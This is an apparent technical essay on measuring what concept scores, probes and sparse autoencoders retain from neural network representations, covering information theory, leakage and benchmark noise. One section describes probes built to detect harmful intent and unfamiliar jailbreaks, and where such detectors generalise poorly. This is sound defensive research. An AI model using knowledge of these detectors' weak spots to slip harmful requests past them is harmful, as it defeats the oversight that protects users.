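A code can hold all the information about a label and still be far longer than necessary. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, give the example of speech. A transcript contains much less information than the sound recording, but it keeps everything about which words the speaker used while losing information about who was speaking. Which information is relevant therefore depends on a second variable, which the researcher has to choose.

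Tishby and colleagues look for a code S that says as much as possible about this second variable, Y, and as little as possible about the original signal, X. They minimise

I(S;X) − β I(S;Y).

The first term is the length of the code in bits, and the second is the relevant information the code keeps. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 the best code assigns the same codeword to everything, and as β grows the code becomes more detailed.

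Suppose each photograph shows a zebra or a horse on grass or sand, all four combinations are equally common, and Y is the animal. The table compares four codes.

| What the code distinguishes | I(S;X) | I(S;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 − β |
| The animal | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β |
| The background | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

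When β is above 1, the code for the animal is best. Tishby and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimal code tends to merge signals that lead to similar predictions about Y. Here the code for the animal is a minimal sufficient statistic, which keeps all the relevant information and as little else as possible. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in representation learning, notes that most distributions have no exact statistic of this kind, so a trade-off is needed.

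The retention measure has a similar structure. The signal is the representation, the code is the set of concept scores kept after the cut-off, and Y is the class label. Accuracy takes the place of I(S;Y). The sparsity ratio does roughly what β does, since a higher ratio favours a smaller set over a more accurate one. The IIS averages over the whole trade-off instead of measuring at one point on it.

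However, the bottleneck method searches all possible codes, while Shen and colleagues fix the concept library and cut-off rule in advance, so their curve could lie well below the best achievable one.

### Few scores, many bits

A cap on the number of concepts is also a poor match for the compression term, because a single score can hold a lot of information. Suppose a representation has two entries, each a whole number from 0 to 999. The concept vector (1000, 1) turns (3, 17) into the score 3,017, from which anyone can read off both entries. This projection reduces two numbers to one without losing any information.

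The compression term may be infinite for real-valued scores. Tishby and colleagues work with finite sets and recommend first rounding continuous signals to a limited number of values. Five scores stored as 32-bit numbers can hold up to 160 bits, and the choice of which five of 4,751 phrases to keep can hold another 54. Identifying an ImageNet class takes only about 10 bits. Five fixed yes-or-no concepts hold at most 5 bits, so they can distinguish no more than 32 classes.

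The cap limits how many numbers a person has to look at, not how much those numbers contain.

### Information that a decoder can use

A linear classifier can't recover the two entries from the score 3,017, because separating them takes a non-linear step. Mutual information doesn't reflect how hard the entries are to recover. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. In a standard public-key scheme, someone with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so the two have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. But a reader who can't break the code can learn the topic only from the plain text.

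Their alternative, usable information, depends on a family 𝒱 of permitted decoders. Each decoder takes an input and gives a probability for every label. Its loss on one example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label, so a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. With H_𝒱(Y|S) as the smallest average loss that any decoder in the family can reach from S, and H_𝒱(Y) as the smallest it can reach with no input, the usable information is

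I_𝒱(S→Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|S).

The family of decoders must allow them to ignore their input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If the family includes every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. For one family of linear predictors of a continuous quantity, it equals the amount of variance that linear regression explains.

Processing can increase usable information. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, and the label is positive whenever x₁ + x₂ is above zero. Suppose also that a decoder can read only one number from its input, but can apply any function to it. From the representation (x₁, x₂), such a decoder gets 75% of the labels right and extracts 0.28 bits. From the concept score x₁ + x₂, it gets every label right and extracts the full 1 bit. The projection does the addition that the decoder wasn't allowed to do,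 while the mutual information with the label stays at 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in general, which can only make existing information easier to use.

The gain depends on the decoder family. A projection alone can't produce any gain for an unrestricted linear decoder, since two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. Shen and colleagues' cut-off rule could produce one, because the printed formula squares each score and keeps its sign, even when nothing is removed. This non-linear step is reversible, so it leaves mutual information unchanged, but it changes what a linear classifier can do. For example, the scores 3, −2 and −2 add up to −1, while their signed squares, 9, −4 and −4, add up to 1. If the label depends on the sign of the sum of signed squares, a linear classifier can get every case right after the squaring but not before it. In principle,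 then, linear retention could exceed 100% even with perfect training.

Retained accuracy is closer to usable information than to mutual information because Shen and colleagues use linear classifiers on both sides, but they count correct answers instead of adding up the losses. Replacing accuracy with usable information would distinguish score A from score B, because a decoder can give both animals a probability of 50% when B is missing. This would take little extra work, since one only has to train the two classifiers to minimise their average loss, measure that loss on new images, and subtract it from the entropy of the labels.

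Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates are reliable if the decoders are simple enough and their losses are bounded. The possible error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the number of images halves it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the usual estimate also assumes the training and test examples come from the same distribution.

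Measuring usable information does not solve the problem of random concepts, because a linear decoder can extract as much from a projection onto enough random directions as from the original representation.

### Almudévar and colleagues' missing bottleneck

Designers of concept bottleneck models train each score to predict a specific concept. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that this training doesn't guarantee a bottleneck, because it rewards a score for containing the concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. Suppose the "striped" score is 2 for stripes on grass, 3 for stripes on sand, −2 for no stripes on grass and −3 for no stripes on sand. Its sign predicts stripes perfectly, but its size also reveals the background. In the worst case, they note, one score could encode the entire image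 and still meet the training objective.

They add a penalty on I(Z_j; X | C_j), where Z_j is the score, C_j is the true concept and X is now the image. This measures how much information the score contains about the image beyond the concept it is named after. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so they minimise an upper bound. For a yes-or-no concept, the bound reduces to the squared distance between the network's score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If the concept is "striped", the penalty pulls the scores of all striped images towards 3, whatever their backgrounds.

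They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score during training. Without noise, the network could use 3.001 for grass and 3.002 for sand while adding almost nothing to the squared distance from the target. The noise hides such small differences. The training loss has three terms, which penalize errors in predicting the label, errors in predicting the concepts, and distance from the targets. The weight of the last term is γ.

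To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties out of the concept lists. In MPI3D, a set of images of an object with seven controlled properties, the label was the object's shape and the concepts were four of the other properties. The two left out were horizontal position, which was related to the label, and vertical position, which was not. In Shapes3D, another artificial dataset, the label was again the shape, and the left-out properties related to it were the colours of the floor and wall. For photographs, they kept 64 of the 143 GPT-3 phrases for CIFAR-10, 12 of 27 groups of bird attributes for CUB-200, and 20 of 85 attributes for AwA2, a collection of animal photographs.

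Each cell of the table shows two percentages, the leakage followed by the accuracy on the label. Leakage here is the share of the uncertainty about the left-out, label-related properties that the scores remove beyond what the true concepts remove. The "rounded" model, ARCBM, turns each predicted concept into a yes or no before it predicts the label.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB-200 | AwA2 |
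|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 | 1.5 / 91.6 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| Rounded | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 | 1.6 / 89.9 |
| Low penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 90.6 |
| Medium penalty | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 0.9 / 90.1 |
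| High penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

On MPI3D, the ordinary bottleneck model identifies the shape 99.9% of the time from scores named after other properties. When the concepts are rounded to yes or no, accuracy falls to 24.2%, which indicates how little the concepts themselves reveal about the shape. The high penalty lowers accuracy by about as much. Relative to the accuracy of the model without concepts, the ordinary model would retain 99.9% and the heavily penalised model 24.9%. These are separately trained networks, so the shares are not retention rates in Shen and colleagues' sense. A measure based on retained accuracy would strongly favour the ordinary model, whose scores are misnamed. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop in accuracy shouldn't count against their method, because the concepts were never enough for the task.

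Concept accuracy does not reveal this. All the models reach 100% on the two artificial datasets, and the ordinary and penalised models differ by at most half a percentage point on the photographs.

The low-penalty result on Shapes3D also shows that the leakage figure is incomplete. Leakage is only 2.5%, but the model classifies every shape correctly, while the rounded concepts support less than 30% accuracy. Information about the shape must be reaching the classifier through the scores. The leakage figure doesn't include this information because it covers only the colours of the floor and wall.

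Some leakage doesn't affect accuracy, so retained accuracy can't detect it. In the ordinary bottleneck model, the scores removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about vertical position on MPI3D and 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation on Shapes3D, although neither property helps to predict the label. The penalty reduced both figures to zero at every strength.

The evidence for the method is weaker on photographs. Even the high penalty lowered leakage on CIFAR-10 only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Leakage on the birds fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, with a reported spread of about one point either way. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is still difficult on varied images, and suggest that success depends on how capable the backbone is.

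The penalty did help with user corrections. In an ordinary bottleneck model, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error, because changing a concept's score also changed any other information the score encoded. Models with a low or medium penalty generally gained the most from corrections, except on AwA2, where leakage was already low and all the methods performed about equally.

Shen and colleagues' least-squares fit to CLIP's scores only superficially resembles this penalty. CLIP's score for "striped" can vary among striped images, so even a perfect fit would reproduce that variation. The fit also changes only the concept vector, so it can't remove anything from the representation.

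### Codes that nobody can read

Tishby and colleagues present their method as a way to quantify "meaningful" information, by which they mean information about Y. The objective doesn't require that a person can understand the code. Any reversible change to a code preserves its mutual information with every other variable, even if the change makes the code unreadable. In the example with four kinds of photograph, the two codewords could be "zebra" and "horse" or "qfg" and "dbk", and each term of the objective would have the same value either way.

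Usable information depends on who or what reads the code, so we could in principle choose a family of decoders that resembles human readers. Nobody has an exact description of that family, and linear classifiers are a poor substitute. They can weigh 4,751 scores at once, which no person can do, and they don't use the concepts' names. Almudévar and colleagues' penalty ties each score to human labels, but it would work just as well with labels for a property nobody cares about, so any meaning comes from the people who chose and labelled the concepts.

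*Network Dissection* (2017) gives an example of a change that preserves information but makes individual units harder to interpret. It counted how many different visual concepts matched at least one of the 256 units in a layer of AlexNet, an early image network. Rotating the representation, which mixes the units together, lowered the count, and larger rotations lowered it further. A rotation is reversible, so it changes neither the representation's mutual information with the label nor the accuracy of an unrestricted linear classifier. For a final representation, Shen and colleagues' retention rate would not change either, because their concept vectors would rotate with the representation and every concept score would stay the same.

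## Retained accuracy and probing

Shen and colleagues' accuracy retention rate is the accuracy of a linear probe on the concept scores divided by the accuracy of a linear probe on the representation. Language model researchers have argued for years about what a probe's accuracy shows, and their objections apply to both accuracies.

They may not apply equally, because the probes differ in size. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a linear probe on ViT-B's 768 numbers has 768,000 weights, while one on 4,751 phrase scores has about 4.75 million. With a plain projection, the extra weights add nothing, but with the non-linear cut-off rule, they may make up for some of the information the concepts lose.

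### Control tasks

Alain and Bengio, who described linear probes in 2016, compared them to thermometers placed at different points in a network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. A probe with enough capacity could learn a task even if its input contains little information about that task.

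In part-of-speech tagging, a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the probe could memorise that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb", without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. A control task measures how well the probe can memorise. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and relabel all the text with these tags. Grammar no longer helps, so the probe has to learn the tags word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 97% of the real tags right and 90% of the random ones, its selectivity is only 7 points, and memorisation could account for most of its accuracy on the real task.

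Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer neural networks with similar accuracy on this task. This supports Shen and colleagues' choice of linear classifiers, at least compared with the flexible decoder in the completeness score.

Photographs don't repeat the way words do, but one could build a similar control from their classes. Sort ImageNet's 1,000 classes into ten natural groups, such as birds, dogs and vehicles, and then into ten random groups, so that one label covers zebras, teapots and fire engines. Suppose the raw representation gives 95% accuracy on the natural groups and 75% on the random ones, and the concept scores give 93% and 73%. Retention is then 98% on the natural groups and 97% on the random ones, so nothing suggests that the concept scores preserve nameable distinctions better than arbitrary ones. If the concept scores gave only 45%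 on the random groups, they would be preserving natural distinctions better.

Researchers need both this check, which changes the labels but keeps the concepts, and a random-concept control, which changes the concepts but keeps the labels. Enough random directions preserve the whole representation, so a probe on them can be exactly as selective as a probe on the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property in question. Even if that is right, high selectivity doesn't show that a direction labelled "striped" represents stripes.

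*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes an assumption behind control tasks, that a representation can't contain the answer to a random task. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A word's random tag never changes, so a representation that identifies each word contains most of what a probe needs to predict the tag. Similarly, a representation that separates 1,000 classes makes random groups of them easier to learn. The comparison therefore needs to include the control accuracy from the raw representation.

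A control also has to match the shortcut the researcher worries about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will lead it to the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The equivalent for zebras would be to shuffle the labels among photographs with the same background, which would not lower the score of a probe that relies only on grass and sand.

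### Description length

A probe's final accuracy doesn't measure how much effort it took to reach that accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) combine accuracy and effort into a single measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations.

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains the idea with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. If they share a model that gives the true label of example i the probability p(yᵢ|xᵢ), the labels cost

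−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

bits, the same loss that defines usable information. But Bob doesn't start out with a trained model. In the online version of the method, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs the full price. Alice and Bob then both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, so a probe that learns quickly makes the later blocks cheap. In the variational version, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Alice pays for the probe directly, through a penalty that grows as its weights need to be specified more precisely.

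Suppose Alice sends 1,000 labels, half "zebra" and half "horse".

| Block | Bits per label, representation | Bits per label, concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 400 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Last 500 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 320 bits | 520 bits |

By the last block the two probes predict equally well, so the retention rate could be 100%. The code for the concept scores is still over 60% longer, because the probe needed more examples to learn to predict from them. One could apply this check to a retention score by reporting the ratio of the two code lengths alongside the ratio of the two accuracies.

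The result could also favour the concepts. If ten well-chosen concepts determine the label, a probe might learn to use them from a few dozen photographs, while a probe on 2,048 raw numbers needs thousands. This advantage would hardly show in the accuracy if both probes were trained on ImageNet's million photographs.

The names of the concepts don't affect this measure either. Suppose the concept vectors are a random set of D perpendicular axes of equal length. A probe with the usual penalty on squared weights then makes the same predictions from the plain scores as from the representation, however many examples it is trained on, so the code lengths are identical.

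### Removing what a probe has found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, address a different gap, between the information a representation contains and the information the network uses. To find out whether a language model uses parts of speech when it predicts words, they remove that information from the representation, pass the result to the model's word-prediction layer, and see how its predictions change. They find the relevant direction with a linear probe, remove the representation's component along it, and repeat until a new linear probe does no better than guessing. For a direction v of length 1, each step replaces the representation x with x − (vᵀx)v. Their main finding was that high probing accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the information for its task.

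A concept vector can achieve full retention even if the network never uses its direction. Suppose every zebra has the representation (1, 1), every horse has (−1, −1), and the network's final classifier uses only the second number. If the vector for "striped" is (1, 0), its score identifies every animal correctly, so retention is 100%. Removing this direction leaves (0, 1) for zebras and (0, −1) for horses, and the network still classifies every animal correctly.

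The example shows none of the information loss that Shen and colleagues look for, yet the network relies entirely on a direction outside the library.

The corresponding check is to remove all the concept library's directions from the representation, run the network's own final classifier on what remains, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing equally many random directions. This works only when the library is small, because removing concept vectors that span the whole representation leaves nothing, and the network fails whatever the concepts mean. The comparison would be useful for 200 visual concepts and a ResNet-50 with 2,048 dimensions. A larger drop than with random directions would show that the network uses the concept directions, but not that their names are right.

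### Sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets

In language models, the features of a sparse autoencoder take the place of named concepts. Its encoder turns a representation x into feature values z, and its decoder rebuilds the representation as x̂ = Wz + b. If the features correspond to real concepts, a probe should need only a few of them.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They took the representation of the last token (a word or part of a word) at layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used autoencoders with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and a million features. From each, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, and trained a logistic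 regression on them. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

The baselines, which included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks, had access to the raw representation. The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether practitioners gain anything from having autoencoder probes available in addition to baseline methods. For each task, they chose the method that scored best on validation data and recorded its test score, first choosing only among the baselines and then including the autoencoder probes. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

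They had expected the features to help more under difficult conditions. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as uneven as 95 to 5, and training sets with up to half the labels corrupted. None of these gave the autoencoder a meaningful advantage on average. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, it often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it responded to the English phrase.

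Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by taking each feature's maximum over all tokens in a prompt. On 60 of the datasets, with 128 features, this raised the share of tasks that the autoencoder won from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they improved the baselines comparably, by adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their account of the project, promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

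The denominator of a retention rate can mislead in the same way, because a weak probe on the raw representation inflates the rate for any set of concepts.

Their analysis of single features also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to what a feature means. A feature that responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation scored 0.82 at telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, because the machine-written texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. Another feature disagreed with many labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but many of the sentences it flagged turned out to be ungrammatical. On examples where a majority of three language models contradicted the dataset's label, this feature did considerably better than logistic regression on the raw representation. A retention rate based on the original labels would count some of those correct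 answers as losses.

### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a narrower test, training probes to detect whether a user intends harm (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*). The training set had 4,046 prompts, some with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. The team tested the probes on held-out prompts of the same kind and on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks not in the training set. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to put a harmful-looking text in capital letters.

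An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the familiar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training set. With five features the gap was small, and with about 20 the probe fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the reverse, reasoning that a few meaningful features would give a probe less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap.

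They also trained probes on the reconstruction x̂. Since x̂ is a linear function of z, a linear probe on all the features could compute anything that a linear probe on x̂ computes. Probing x̂ therefore separates what the autoencoder has lost from what the limit on features excludes. With the original autoencoder, the probe on x̂ scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original representation on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. If these are differences in AUC, the reconstruction retains 99.6% of the probe's performance above the 0.5 expected from guessing on familiar prompts, and about 90% on unfamiliar ones. Shen and colleagues measure retention on images of the same kind as the training images, so their measurement could miss a loss like the one on unfamiliar prompts.

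Before the comparison, the team used autoencoder features to find and remove accidental differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, such as questions appearing only in the harmless set. This favoured the raw probe, which would otherwise presumably have learned some of these differences and generalised less well.

### SAEBench and its noise

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made probing with a few features a standard test for new autoencoders. The original version uses five datasets, on subjects such as professions, sentiment and programming languages, and a later version uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each version five times with different random seeds on one autoencoder with about 65,000 features. The table gives the average accuracy, then the smallest difference in percentage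 points that comparing two single runs can reliably detect.

| Version | One feature | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 datasets | 72.2% (3.5) | 85.2% (1.2) |
| 113 datasets | 76.3% (0.4) | 80.0% (0.8) |

These are plain accuracies, not divided by the accuracy of a raw probe. The noise matters because developers typically compare close variants of one design. When Chanin trained four such variants three times each, a different one scored highest each time on the five-dataset version with one feature.

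To check whether probing measures the right thing, Chanin used artificial data with 16,384 known features from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). He trained 35 autoencoders on this data and gave them tasks such as detecting whether a particular feature was active. Autoencoders whose directions matched the true features more closely tended to score higher on probing. When probes could use four features, the rank correlation was 0.76 for tasks about a single feature that the autoencoders should have learned. Chanin judged the 113-dataset version of probing the most reliable of the general quality tests in the audit.

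But accuracy can be close to 100% even when an autoencoder's features point well away from the true ones. With 16 features, nearly every autoencoder was more than 99% accurate on the single-feature tasks, yet the average similarity between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a random baseline like those researchers had tried on image concepts. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with comparison versions that had some parts fixed at random values. One version fixed the decoder's directions, and another fixed the encoder's, so that chance determined which texts activate a feature, apart from a threshold that training could adjust. A milder version let the decoder's directions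 change but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

On SAEBench's five datasets, with a single feature per concept, the headline accuracy was 0.72 for full training and 0.69 for the baselines. Guessing scores 0.50, so the baselines achieved 86% of full training's improvement over guessing. At one sparsity setting, a random decoder matched full training at 0.70, and a random encoder reached 0.65. Across all settings, the baselines differed from full training by 0.001 to 0.07.

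Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with any concept by chance. A rough calculation supports this explanation. Gemma-2-2B's representation has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a random direction and a given concept's direction is typically about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. The best of 100 random directions would reach about 0.05, and the best of 73,728 about 0.09. That is still a weak match, but the probe uses labels to choose its feature, so it gets the best match in the whole dictionary. Shen and colleagues' cut-off rule chooses concepts without labels, so a large random library benefits less from its size, although the classifier they train afterwards does use labels.

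Chanin's correlations don't conflict with this result, because a test can rank trained autoencoders in roughly the right order even if most of each score comes from the representation and the size of the dictionary. In that case, a score is informative only when compared with that of a random baseline of the same size. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They suggest that a design that clearly beat the baselines would give stronger evidence of having learned real features.

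### Putting the reconstruction back

Another common measure doesn't require a new classifier. Researchers replace the representation x with the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂, let the remaining layers of the language model run as usual, and record how well the model predicts the next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered is

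(L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_model),

where L_model is the loss of the unaltered model and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the representation.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the unaltered model, 2.3 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. Loss recovered is then 9.7/10, or 97%. However, a rise of 0.3 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about a quarter on (geometric) average, which is a serious deterioration. The percentage is high because zeros damage the model so badly. If the baseline were the average representation instead, with a loss of 6.0, the same reconstruction would score 92.5%. Like the completeness score, the measure depends heavily on the baseline chosen to represent no information.

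Its advantage over retained accuracy is that nothing after the reconstruction can adapt. A new probe can learn to read scores that are scrambled or misnamed, but the model's later layers were trained on the original format. The measure is also sensitive only to information those layers use, so it comes closer to amnesic probing than a new classifier does. The completeness score also keeps the later layers, but its decoder learns from the labels, while the usual sparse autoencoder learns only to rebuild the representation.

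Loss recovered also covers everything the model predicts, without requiring anyone to choose labels. But it is an average over ordinary text, so it can hide the removal of rare information. A reconstruction might preserve nearly all of the model's ability to predict text and still omit the information that identifies a harmful request with an unfamiliar jailbreak.

A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the features are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. On Gemma, the fully trained autoencoder reproduced 85% of the variation, and the one with nearly random directions reproduced 79%. These figures measure closeness to the original representation,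 which is related to loss recovered but not the same. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction quality may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones did slightly better on probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Whether probing is a fair test

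Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiments don't test how well an autoencoder decomposes a representation. He argued that even a perfect set of human-understandable features might not produce a probe that generalises better than an ordinary one. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, a question that isn't specific to autoencoders.

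A hypothetical case supports his view. A perfect dictionary might have separate features for requests about explosives, stalking, forged documents and hundreds of other dangers. "Harmful" would then mean that at least one of these features is active, and a probe limited to 20 features would miss most of them. The probe would score low because of the limit, not because of the quality of the features. A retention rate measured with five concepts per image could be low for the same reason if a class covers things that look very different.

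A member of the DeepMind team replied that a complete and crisp decomposition should still have done better, and that such a large gap suggests a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or because the autoencoder is poor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that probing with autoencoders also works poorly on artificial data built from known features, where the concepts certainly exist. The autoencoders are therefore at least part of the problem, though harmful intent may still not be a real concept for the model.

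Another participant in the discussion thought the comparison was unfair, because a probe trained on labels is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have defined, while the autoencoder might find the model's own slightly different version of it. The participant also argued that features are nearly linear and contain less information than the representation, so a probe on them can learn only a subset of what an ordinary probe can. That conclusion is too strong, because the encoder's thresholds are non-linear. If a label is positive when x₁ is either above 1 or below −1, no linear probe on x₁ can predict it, but a linear probe on the two features max(x₁ − 1, 0) and max(−x₁ − 1, 0) can. The point about the model's own concepts is better, and it leads to the suggestion that researchers try to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of a human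 label.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results concern concepts researchers had already specified, whereas the strength of autoencoders is finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, such as an unexpected predictor of illness. This is a reasonable defence of autoencoders, but it doesn't cover retention scores for a fixed list of phrases, because the researchers choose those concepts in advance.

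Marks thinks a fairer test would let people read the feature descriptions and decide which features a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks, with a language model as the judge. On two of the tasks, cutting eight features down to the single most relevant one raised the AUC on unfamiliar prompts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar prompts. On the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight.

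Marks and his co-workers had earlier used such judgements, without gender labels, to remove gender from a classifier that identifies people's professions from their biographies. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which makes the result less impressive. SAEBench includes a test based on the same idea, in which an algorithm picks the features to remove. In Chanin's audit, this test at its standard setting ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

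## Concept scores that carry more than their concepts

Almudévar and colleagues argue that in bottleneck models, a score named "striped" can contain information beyond whether stripes are present. Researchers call this leakage, and the extra information can be about the label or other concepts. Any accuracy that comes from leakage counts toward the retention rate as if it came from the concepts themselves.

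### A stripe score that identifies four animals

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of zebras on grass, tigers in forest, horses on grass and gorillas in forest. A researcher trains a score to give the probability that the animal has stripes, but grass in the background also raises the score slightly.

| Animal | Stripes | Background | "Striped" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Yes | Grass | 0.98 |
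| Tiger | Yes | Forest | 0.85 |
| Horse | No | Grass | 0.15 |
| Gorilla | No | Forest | 0.02 |

If the researcher rounds each score to yes or no, the result is correct about the stripes in every photograph. But the exact scores also identify the species. A linear classifier can give each class its own interval on a number line, so it can learn that scores near 0.98 mean zebra and scores near 0.85 mean tiger. If the raw representation supports 100% accuracy, this one score retains all of that accuracy. Someone who knew only whether the animal had stripes would get half the photographs right. The rest of the accuracy comes from the background, which isn't part of the concept "striped".

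Leakage can arise when researchers train the concept scores and the final classifier together, because encoding extra label information in a score reduces errors on the label. It can also arise when they fit the scores without any labels, because other properties of the image may vary along the same direction as the concept. Shen and colleagues fit their phrase vectors to CLIP's scores without using class labels, so any leakage from those vectors would arise in this second way. The networks they test have already learned to separate classes, so a phrase score has plenty of label information to pick up.

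### Digits and blobs

Researchers first demonstrated leakage in 2021. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) credit Margeloiu and co-workers' *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* with showing it in jointly trained models. Mahinpei and co-workers then showed it in models whose concept scores were trained first. Their model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". They removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images, so both concepts were always absent and could not help. The model still got about 69% of the answers right.

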